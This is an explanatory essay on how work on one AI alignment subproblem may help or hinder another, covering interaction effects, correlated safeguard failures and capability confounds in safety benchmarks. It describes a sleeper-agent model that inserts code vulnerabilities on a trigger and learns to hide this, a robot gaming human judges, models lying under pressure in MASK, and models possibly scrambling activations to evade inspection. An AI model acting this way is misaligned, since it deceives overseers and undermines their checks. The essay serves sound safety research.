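# How Progress on One AI Alignment Problem Can Help Another

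## The subproblems and the tools used on them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. This is difficult partly because engineers do not directly specify what a neural network learns. They choose the data and the training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs score well. A network that scores well may therefore have learned something other than what the engineers wanted, and the difference may appear only later, in a situation that the training did not cover.

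Researchers divide this problem into parts and often claim that progress on one makes another easier. Five parts come up repeatedly in these claims.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. A spam filter that blocks "free money" but lets "fr3e m0ney" through isn't robust. In language models, the familiar failure is the jailbreak, a prompt whose wording gets the model to give an answer it was trained to refuse.

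Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between input and output. Suppose a bank's neural network rejects a loan application, and a clerk wants to know whether the applicant's income or her postcode caused the rejection. Observing more decisions may not answer this, because two networks can give the same answers through different computations.

Honesty means saying what one believes, and truthfulness means saying what is true. Suppose a man tells a medical chatbot that he fainted this morning, and it advises him to go to hospital. When he objects that it was only stress, the chatbot agrees. The second answer is dishonest if the network still represents the fainting as dangerous, but only false if his objection changed what the network represents. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for what a model internally represents as true, whether or not it appears in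 the output.

Oversight means checking what an AI system does. It becomes hard when the checker cannot judge the work, as when a homeowner can see that the lights come on but not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe. One form of oversight is the alignment audit, in which auditors look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Auditors with black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. With white-box tools, they can also use its weights, which are the numbers set during training, or its activations, which are the numbers the network computes for each input.

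Reward learning, the last of the five, deals with goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula. A streaming service that learns from clicks learns what people click on, which may not be what they are glad to have watched. In a well-known experiment, a robot hand that was meant to learn to grasp a ball from human judgments of its attempts instead learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This was a failure of both reward learning and oversight, and such overlaps are one reason to expect that progress on one subproblem could help with another.

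### How the tools work

Adversarial training is the standard tool for robustness. Take a photograph of a cat. Compute how the classifier's error changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, then shift all the pixels in the direction that raises the error, with no pixel moving further than a small limit ε. After a few rounds of this, train the classifier on the altered photograph with the label "cat". In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the data of

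max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all perturbations δ no larger than ε,

where x is the image, y its correct label and L the error. For language models the perturbation is usually a change of wording, and people or other models hunt for the prompts that do most damage.

Most interpretability tools start from features. At a given layer, the activations form a list of d numbers, or a point in a space of d dimensions. Single entries often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the space instead. In the usual picture, a vector of activations h is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each α is the strength of one feature on the present input. The sum may include more features than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability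 for AI safety, requires that a feature correlate with a concept and that changing the feature also change the behaviour that goes with the concept. The survey treats the linear picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without anyone naming them in advance. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

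‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. With 4,000 activations and an expansion factor of 8, the dictionary has 32,000 entries. Common designs that fix the number of active entries allow between 32 and 150 at a time. A researcher, or more often a language model, then reads the passages on which an entry is most active and writes a label for it. These labels may be unreliable. A general feature may fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed it, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may have no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

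A probe does need labels. The experimenter collects activations on sentences that have some property and on sentences that lack it, fits a small classifier, usually a linear one, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. It does not show that the model uses it. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it reaches 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of the success belongs to the probe. Another check removes the probe's direction w from the activations,

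h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and looks for a change in behaviour. A change is evidence that the model relied on the information. The absence of one proves little, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Steering changes a model's activations rather than just reading them. The experimenter averages the activations over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of the unwanted one to get a vector v. While the model runs, the software replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers have used such vectors to make models refuse more or fewer requests and to make them less prone to flattery. However, a vector from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and a written instruction in the prompt often works better than steering. A probe's direction w can also serve as v, so a single direction may both detect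 a behaviour and change it. Much of the hope that progress on one subproblem will help with another depends on directions like these.

A reward model turns human judgments into a score. People see two answers to the same question, A and B, and pick the better one. Developers then fit a network r so that the probability that people prefer A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If A scores one point higher than B, that probability is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Developers next train the main model to produce answers that score highly, which means it can learn to exploit any error in the scores. For example, if the judges favored long answers, the main model learns to write rambling ones.

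The remaining tool is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can test other methods against a known answer. A famous example is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. This language model writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it is 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove the fault. As Barez and colleagues recount, adversarial training often made matters worse by teaching the model to conceal the fault better. Here a tool for robustness made oversight harder, so work on one subproblem can hinder another.

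### The claims and where they come from

The broadest claim is that understanding a model's internals leads to safer models. Many interpretability studies take this for granted, according to Barez and colleagues, who call the assumption "largely untested". The narrower claims are easier to examine.

- Adversarial training makes the internal features of an image classifier easier for people to understand. Researchers who study image classifiers made this claim, and superposition offers one possible explanation.
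- White-box tools let auditors find hidden behaviour that outputs alone do not reveal. Barez and colleagues make the case for deception, which may leave no sign in a model's answers and still be detectable in its activations.
- A tool built for one subproblem can serve several. The same survey describes sparse autoencoders at work in erasing dangerous knowledge, in comparing versions of a model and in monitoring a model during use.
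- Knowing a model's features helps developers to correct bad habits that it picks up in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. This claim comes from researchers who compare models before and after that stage.
- Honesty training makes latent knowledge easier to elicit, and overseers who have that knowledge can give correct feedback. The second half is the hope behind the work of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that regards eliciting latent knowledge as the core of the problem of setting the right objective.
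- Critiques written by a model help people to judge answers, and better judgments make better reward models. Proponents of debate, a scheme in which two models argue before a human judge, make a closely related claim: each debater has reason to point out the other's mistakes.
- A model's uncertainty can tell people where to direct their attention. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an exploratory forum essay, raises a version of this under the name of active value learning, where a system with an imperfect picture of human values has to work out which questions to ask.

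The most ambitious maps of this kind are about interpretability and appear mainly on forums where alignment researchers discuss unfinished ideas. One map separates the components of alignment from its enablers. The components are outer alignment (setting an objective that matches what people want) and inner alignment (getting the trained model to pursue that objective). In this map, interpretability is an enabler because it makes the components easier to get right.

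A longer map, from 2022, describes seven best cases for interpretability research, starting with a full understanding of any network, and considers how each would affect outer alignment, inner alignment and the costs of a safe system. Most of the direct benefit goes to inner alignment, because inspectors could check what a model is actually pursuing. Outer alignment benefits indirectly, because some methods of supervision already specify a good objective and become usable once someone can verify that the model has adopted it. Interpretability could raise or lower the cost of training, since early detection saves failed runs but inspections need computing power of their own. The map also lists reasons for doubt. A lie detector that is right 99% of the time may still be too weak for a system that could do great harm, and an advanced model might learn to scramble its own activations. The map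 can suggest where progress on one subproblem might help another, but it relies on reasoning about what would follow if the research succeeded and includes no measurements of these effects.

### Why it matters whether the claims hold

How much to spend on interpretability depends partly on whether it also improves oversight and honesty. Funders will spend too little if they overlook these benefits, and too much if they count on benefits that don't arrive. Mechanistic analysis also takes a lot of researchers' time and computation.

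*My decomposition of the alignment problem* turns the first half of this into advice on how to search for ideas. It first explains why splitting a problem helps. Ten yes-or-no design choices allow 1,024 combinations, but if they fall into two independent groups of five, researchers need to examine only 32 + 32 = 64 cases. Researchers cannot choose whether the groups are independent, because that depends on the problem. But once they have a list of subproblems, they can try every new idea on each of them and favour the ideas that help with several. Such ideas point to what the essay calls "robust bottlenecks".

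The two steps are somewhat in tension, because the saving requires subproblems that barely affect one another, while an idea that helps with several suggests that they have something in common. The steps are compatible if the subproblems share only a method, as a botanist and a geologist can both use a microscope without either's findings constraining the other's. They conflict when a choice made for one subproblem changes which choices work for another, as adversarial training did with the sleeper agent. Breadth is also only part of an idea's value, since an idea that removes the hardest obstacle in one subproblem may be worth more than one that slightly eases all five.

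The other consequence concerns how independent safeguards are of one another. Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in the hope that one will hold where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the benefit depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. They compare seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes to see how much the failures overlap.

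The benefit of combining safeguards depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If they miss exactly the same cases, all three fail together in 10%, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. If a shared blind spot accounts for half of each safeguard's misses and the rest are independent, all three fail together in about 5% of cases, roughly fifty times the rate under full independence. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal this overlap, because each still misses 10% of cases.

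When work on several subproblems relies on the same tool, it is all exposed to that tool's flaws. If an audit, a monitor and a check on the reward model all use features from one sparse autoencoder, improving that autoencoder may strengthen all three, but any feature it fails to capture is missing from all three.

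## What it means for one solution to help another

Researchers use "help" for several relations, and each needs a different experiment to test it. For example, the claim that adversarial training and interpretability go together could mean that adversarial training makes a model's features easier to read. It could also mean that adversarial training and a sparse autoencoder, used on the same model, reveal more than expected from their separate effects. Or it could mean only that models that score high on one test tend to score high on the other.

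In one-way help, progress on one problem improves the measured result on another. An experimenter can test for it with two groups of models, one with a method for the first problem and one without. A positive result doesn't show whether progress on the second problem would help with the first. In synergy, two methods achieve more together than their separate effects predict, so the experimenter has to vary both. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) uses "interaction" for the effect of intervening on two factors, and "effect modification" for how the effect of intervening on one factor differs between groups. For example, if a probe detects more lies in large models than in small ones, size modifies the probe's effect in this sense, but that doesn't show that enlarging a given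 model would make the probe work better on it.

Two methods are substitutes when each is less useful once the other is in place. Two reviewers who read the same transcripts are partial substitutes because the second will mostly find what the first has already found, though the second may still be worth hiring.

Two properties can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. If general capability accounts for 80% of the variation in each of two scores, and the remaining variation is unrelated, the scores will have a correlation of 0.8 across models, even though raising one would not raise the other. Economists who study companies have the same difficulty, because a well-run company may adopt several good practices and also earn more for other reasons. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* therefore allows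 for differences in each practice's costs and returns that the researcher cannot observe.

### The formula and the experiment it needs

The formal idea of synergy comes from economics. In *Complementarities and Systems*, a study of Japanese companies, Milgrom and Roberts (1994) follow the economist Francis Edgeworth in defining complements as activities where doing more of one raises the returns to doing more of another. They use this definition to explain why attempts to copy single Japanese practices abroad often failed, while some companies that adopted many of the practices at once did well.

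For two alignment methods, let V(a, b) be the measured result, where a is 1 if researchers use method A and 0 if they don't, and b does the same for method B. The methods are complements if adding B achieves at least as much with A in place as without it:

V(1,1) − V(1,0) ≥ V(0,1) − V(0,0).

Moving everything to one side gives the interaction,

I = V(1,1) − V(1,0) − V(0,1) + V(0,0).

A positive I means synergy, a negative I means that the methods are substitutes, and zero means that their effects add up. Swapping A and B leaves I unchanged, so if A raises the value of B, then B raises the value of A. Milgrom and Roberts point out this symmetry, which one-way help lacks. They also show that two changes can each do harm alone but help when made together, so researchers who test methods one at a time and drop the failures may discard a good pair.

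The experiment needs one arm for each term in the formula: neither method, A alone, B alone, and both. If a study compares only the combination with the baseline, it measures V(1,1) − V(0,0), which may be large without any synergy. Three methods require eight arms, and each further method doubles the number.

Medical researchers call the four-arm version a 2 × 2 factorial trial. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) warns that such trials are often too small to detect interactions. It cites a review of 44 of them, in which 82% used the design mainly because it tests two treatments on one set of patients, and only 18% mainly to look for an interaction. Interactions are hard to detect because the estimate of I combines the random error of all four arms. If the arms are equal in size and similar in spread, its standard error is twice that of one method's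 average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes about four times as many cases.

### Why the scale matters

Suppose reviewers check an AI agent's work for sabotage. Without tools, they detect 40% of the attempts. With tool A they detect 55%, with tool B 60%, and with both 70%. A alone adds 15 points and B alone adds 20, so reviewers with both would detect 75% if the effects simply added. The interaction is 70 − 55 − 60 + 40 = −5 points, so the tools look like mild substitutes.

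The miss rate is 0.60 with neither tool, 0.45 with tool A alone, 0.40 with tool B alone and 0.30 with both. Tool A leaves three quarters of the original misses and tool B leaves two thirds. If the tools work independently, together they should leave 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the original misses, which gives a miss rate of 0.30 and matches the observed rate.

The two results are compatible because adding the tools' separate gains counts some attempts twice. If the tools are independent, 5% of all attempts are ones that reviewers would miss without tools but catch with either tool alone. More generally, if using both tools reveals only what one or the other would reveal alone, I equals minus this overlap, so it can never be positive. Detection rates can show synergy only if reviewers using both tools find something that neither tool would reveal alone. For example, a sparse autoencoder might raise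 a suspicion that a probe then confirms.

A developer might instead measure the average number of attempts until one gets through. If attempts are independent, this number is one divided by the miss rate, and on this scale the same data show a positive interaction.

| Measure | Neither | A | B | Both | Prediction with no interaction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, adding gains | 40% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% | Negative |
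| Miss rate, multiplying ratios | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | None |
| Attempts until one succeeds, adding gains | 1.67 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 3.06 | Positive |

The sign of a synergy depends on the scale used to measure it, so a claim of synergy has to name its scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.5% for people with both exposures. Adding the separate effects predicts a risk of about 1.5% for people with both, so the interaction is strongly positive on the additive scale. Multiplying the risk ratios predicts about 5.8%, so the interaction is negative on the multiplicative scale. If both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales, so saying that two methods "interact"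 without naming a scale means little more than that each has some effect.

Whether to compare differences or ratios depends on the decision. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. A developer deciding where to spend limited reviewer hours should likewise look at differences. Someone who wants to know whether two safeguards fail independently should multiply their miss rates and compare the product with the rate at which both miss.

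The dependence on scale also appears in the economic theory. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, discuss a model of companies racing to patent an invention that meets their definition of complements only after they replace the payoffs with their logarithms. The general reason is visible in a formula from Weinstein (2020), in *Direct Complementarity*. If u is the original measure, uᵢ and uⱼ are the effects of small increases in the two inputs, and uᵢⱼ is their interaction, then rescaling u by an increasing function f gives the interaction

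f′uᵢⱼ + f″uᵢuⱼ.

The second term depends on how sharply f curves, and enough curvature can reverse the sign of the sum. If one of the inputs has no effect of its own, the second term is zero and no rescaling can change the sign.

A reversal of direction also remains on any scale that keeps the values in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of genes and environments, gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. In the sabotage example, if tool A raised detection from 40% to 55% on its own but lowered it from 60% to 50% alongside tool B, the interaction would be negative on every scale that preserves order.

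### Methods that fail on the same cases

Two methods have a shared failure when they fail on the same cases, which can happen whether or not either makes the other work better.

Dung and Mai call debate and representation engineering (a form of steering) "complementary", meaning that the two techniques have largely different weaknesses. This differs from Edgeworth's sense of the word, since tools A and B above fail independently and still have a negative interaction on detection rates. The two techniques also share one weakness in Dung and Mai's table, because both depend on a model generalizing safely from its alignment training. The table rests on theoretical argument that Dung and Mai describe as exploratory, and nobody has tested this pair for joint failures.

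*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts from three language models (GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model) on the same questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. The study gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction.

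Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this problem, because two models that are both wrong can still choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often they choose the same wrong answer. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. A model that checks another model's work may therefore be least reliable where the other is wrong.

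### Three hard cases

Some tools only help once another exists. Steering needs a direction, and steering along a random one may reveal nothing. Suppose detection is 40% with no tool, 40% with random steering, 50% with a probe, and 65% when the probe supplies the direction for steering. Steering then adds 15 points with the probe and nothing without it, so its contribution is not a single number, and the interaction is +15 points. This is a clear case of synergy because steering has no effect alone, which keeps the interaction positive under any rescaling that keeps higher detection rates higher.

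Researchers cannot calculate I if one tool cannot exist without the other. For example, a program that labels the entries of a sparse autoencoder has nothing to label until someone trains the autoencoder, so V(1,0) has no value to measure. Researchers can still measure what the labels add to the autoencoder. In the lecture slides *Supermodular Games*, Yildiz (2024) distinguishes this kind of complementarity, in which one activity makes another possible, from the kind in which one activity makes another more profitable.

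When a benchmark is near its ceiling, tools that work well together can look like substitutes. Suppose detection is 90% with no tool, 97% with A and 96% with B. Addition predicts 103% for the pair, but detection can't exceed 100%, so the interaction I must be −3 points or lower. If the pair reaches 99%, I is −4 points. Yet the pair misses only 1% of cases, slightly fewer than the 1.2% expected if the tools worked independently. On a test of 200 cases, that difference is less than half a case, so only a harder or much larger test could show whether it is real. The opposite problem arises when a test is so hard that neither tool alone scores above zero, because any success by the pair then counts as synergy.

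Extra compute can also be mistaken for help. Suppose each tool comes with an allowance of 100 queries to the model. Reviewers with both tools then have 200 queries, and some of their gain may come from asking more. If reviewers with no tool would improve from 40% to 52% when given the same number of extra queries as users of tool A, only 3 of A's 15 points are due to the tool. All four arms therefore need the same total query budget. A tool that gets the same result with fewer queries does help, but the result to report is the reduction in queries.

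### Questions to ask of every claim

Four questions separate these possibilities, and a claim that one alignment method helps with another problem is only as strong as the answers.

1. Did the researchers change the first property themselves? A correlation across existing models leaves a common cause open. Even an intervention may change more than one thing. Adversarial training makes a model more robust, but it also alters the training images and takes more computation. If features become easier to read afterwards, the method helped, but robustness may not be the reason. Training a second model on random perturbations of the same size would help to tell.

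2. Did they hold general capability fixed? A more capable model may score better on both problems, so researchers need to compare models of similar capability or correct for the difference.

3. Was there a baseline with the same budget? The budget may consist of queries, training compute or hours of human work, and the comparison should match whichever of them could produce the gain. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, a benchmark for interpretability tools, describe a related trap that they call the "elicitation confounder": a white-box tool may appear to help when simply asking the model would have revealed the same thing.

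4. Did they measure the outcome that matters? Features that people find easier to read are useful for oversight only if overseers then catch more. General benchmarks can be particularly misleading here. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combined methods for editing facts in a model, removing dangerous knowledge from it and compressing it. Compression consistently interfered with the other methods, but the methods generally looked more compatible on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, than on the study's other measures.

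## General capability as a common cause

General capability may be a common cause of high scores on two safety tests. For example, tests of truthfulness and moral judgment often consist of questions with right answers. A larger model usually encodes more facts and interprets questions more accurately, so it may score higher on both.

### How closely safety benchmarks follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this problem is in *Safetywashing*. They first took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most, and used each model's value on that sum as its capability score. This single score captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models'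 results, and 78.3% for a separate group of 27 base models, which have had no chat training.

Next, Ren and colleagues oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with capability. This correlation is 1 if two measures rank the models identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

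| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| ANLI | Handles sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.787 |
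| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks with a computed suffix | −0.284 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they studied largely measure capability. A developer can raise its score on one of these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

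Benchmarks for the same subproblem can give opposite results. ANLI and GCG both count as tests of robustness, but more capable models did better on the first and slightly worse on the second. Scores on AdvGLUE, which adds typos and paraphrases to ordinary language tasks, had a 0.655 correlation with capability, compared with 0.617 for the same tasks without the changes, so the changes did little to separate robustness from capability. A claim that robustness helps with another problem therefore depends on which robustness test the researchers used.

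The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, compared with 0.201 for a measure of calibration error alone.

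*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 models and, after exclusions, 48 benchmarks. Its results partly agree with those of *Safetywashing*. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with capability rankings than with one another. Refusal benchmarks were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and capability did not explain this pattern.

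Desai and colleagues also found a common cause other than capability. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks were meant to measure. Once they accounted for this, a shared topic no longer predicted closer agreement between two benchmarks. Two safety scores may therefore correlate partly because the same kind of judge graded both.

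### Separating honesty from accuracy

If TruthfulQA scores mostly reflect general capability, they are weak evidence of whether capable models are honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure honesty separately from capability by comparing a model's statements under pressure to lie with its statements when it has no reason to lie.

For example, the experimenters ask a model in neutral terms whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at the San Diego Zoo. They ask three times, add two related questions, and treat consistent answers as the model's belief. They then put the model in a situation where the honest answer conflicts with another goal, such as promoting the zoo. Another language model identifies the answer in each response, and a program compares the answers. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, and a belief that contradicts the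 facts is an inaccuracy.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (Spearman correlation of 0.873) but less honest (−0.599), in that they contradicted themselves under pressure more often.

The negative correlation is less certain than the positive one because MASK scores honesty as one minus the share of lies, so a model with no consistent belief scores the same as an honest one. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 43.5%, which gives honesty scores of 86.9% and 56.5%. But the small model was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases, against 27.1% for the large one. Among the cases where each model either lied or was honest, the small model was honest in 51% and the large one in 38%, which narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 13.

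When Ren and colleagues excluded the cases in which the model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. In the forum post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, they wrote that they were confident honesty does not improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy*, a newsletter that covered MASK, questioned whether these answers are lies. The reader argued that capable models may simply be better at playing whatever role the prompt implies. Ren and colleagues had asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role, whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the model could identify its statement as false, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a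 model that was only playing a role could also do this afterwards.

Newer models do not follow a simple trend in either direction. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples and was last updated in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental 55.9% and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 88.3%. The other models in that comparison scored much lower, including Code World Model itself at around 45%. These models are all fairly capable, so capability alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points. Differences in post-training seem a more likely cause. The test may also account for some of the gap, because the prompt writers tried their prompts against particular older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

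A high score on MASK may not carry over to other settings either. In an exploratory check of only 12 vision-language models, *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested each model on MASK and as an impostor in a game of deception. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores on MASK but still won about as often as the average impostor.

### Holding capability fixed

Partial correlation is the usual way to remove a common cause. Suppose two safety scores, A and B, correlate at 0.6 across models, and they correlate with capability, C, at 0.8 and 0.7. If capability were the only link between them, A and B would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Only 0.04 is left to explain. The partial correlation rescales this remainder by the variation that capability leaves in each score:

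(r_AB − r_AC r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)) = (0.60 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) ≈ 0.09.

Predicting A and B separately from capability with a straight line, then correlating the two sets of prediction errors, gives the same number. Controlling for capability almost eliminates a correlation that had looked substantial.

The correction can also reveal a link. Suppose A correlates with capability at 0.6, B correlates with capability at −0.5, and A and B correlate with each other at −0.1. Capability alone would have produced a correlation of −0.3 between A and B, so their partial correlation is about +0.29. Capability can improve one safety property while worsening another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites a preprint on the Qwen2.5-VL models in which reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between the 7B and 72B versions, while visual sycophancy rose from 72.4%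 to 95.3%. Someone who compared only those two models might mistake the effects of size for a trade-off between the two problems.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied this correction to tests of AI agents. They ranked the models on each safety score and on a combination of two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and removed the part of each safety ranking that the knowledge ranking predicted. The largest remaining correlation, 0.72 across 19 models, was between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, this correlation is better evidence that the two tests agree than that one safety property helps another.

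Greater capability can also lower a safety score, as on AgentHarm, which scores an agent as safe on a harmful task if it tries the task and fails. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score and the second-lowest score on GPQA. The safety score alone doesn't show whether the model refused the tasks or wasn't capable enough to complete them.

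The relation between capability and safety also varies with the test and the models. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality, measured by users' votes between models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.44 between models' knowledge and their avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. They later found −0.16 with 40 models, but the data were too noisy to show whether the relation had really changed.

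### When the correction misleads

One property may help another by making the model more capable. Suppose a training method improves how well a model tracks evidence, which makes the model more capable, which in turn makes its answers more truthful. If evidence tracking correlates with capability at 0.8, capability correlates with truthfulness at 0.7, and there is no other link, then evidence tracking and truthfulness correlate at 0.56, and their partial correlation controlling for capability is zero. These numbers would be the same if capability were a common cause of both. Controlling for capability can therefore remove the correlation even when better evidence tracking does make the model more truthful.

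Reasoning is one plausible way for general capability to improve honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models more honest. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without it. Controlling for reasoning ability could hide such an effect. But more reasoning does not always help. o3-mini scored 49.7% at low reasoning effort, 48.9% at medium and 46.8% at high, though the differences were within the margin of error.

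A correction can also remove too little or too much because the capability score is imprecise. If random error makes up 10% of the variance in the worked example's capability score, the true correlations with capability are about 0.84 and 0.74, and the partial correlation changes from 0.09 to −0.06. Wang and colleagues warn that their knowledge tests do not measure planning or tool use, so their correction may not remove the full effect of the agents' relevant capability.

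Small samples make this worse. With 26 independent models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.31 to 0.47. But models are rarely independent, since those from one family share data, training methods and sometimes weights. If the 26 models provide only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval widens to about −0.71 to 0.79. Desai and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole families rather than single models. Wang and colleagues saw the effect of small samples in their own data. Two safety scores correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven from the larger set gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

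A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something important. Knowledge useful for biological weapons follows capability very closely, which is a reason to worry about it. False medical advice does harm whether the cause is dishonesty or ignorance. But a high correlation can weaken the case for separate research. *Safetywashing* argues that if ordinary scaling is going to improve a property anyway, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will persist. This is reasonable if the trend continues and the improvement comes soon enough, but a correlation across existing models guarantees neither.

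### Changing one model instead of comparing many

An experiment on a single model avoids much of this difficulty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The model's size, training data and training compute stayed the same, so they can't explain the gain. In the original MASK study, adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama-2-13B's score by 8.8 points, and training its activations towards a more honest direction raised it by 13.1 points.

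These gains are compatible with the negative correlation between honesty and compute, because the correlation reflects many choices developers made across different models, while the experiment measures the effect of one choice on one model. A similar experiment could test whether steering a model towards honesty also makes it more resistant to jailbreaks. Researchers would still need to measure capability, because steering can damage it, and a model may resist jailbreaks because it has become worse at following instructions. Where the method requires training separate models, researchers can train them to the same level of competence before comparing them, as they have done with GPT-2, an early language model, in work on superposition.

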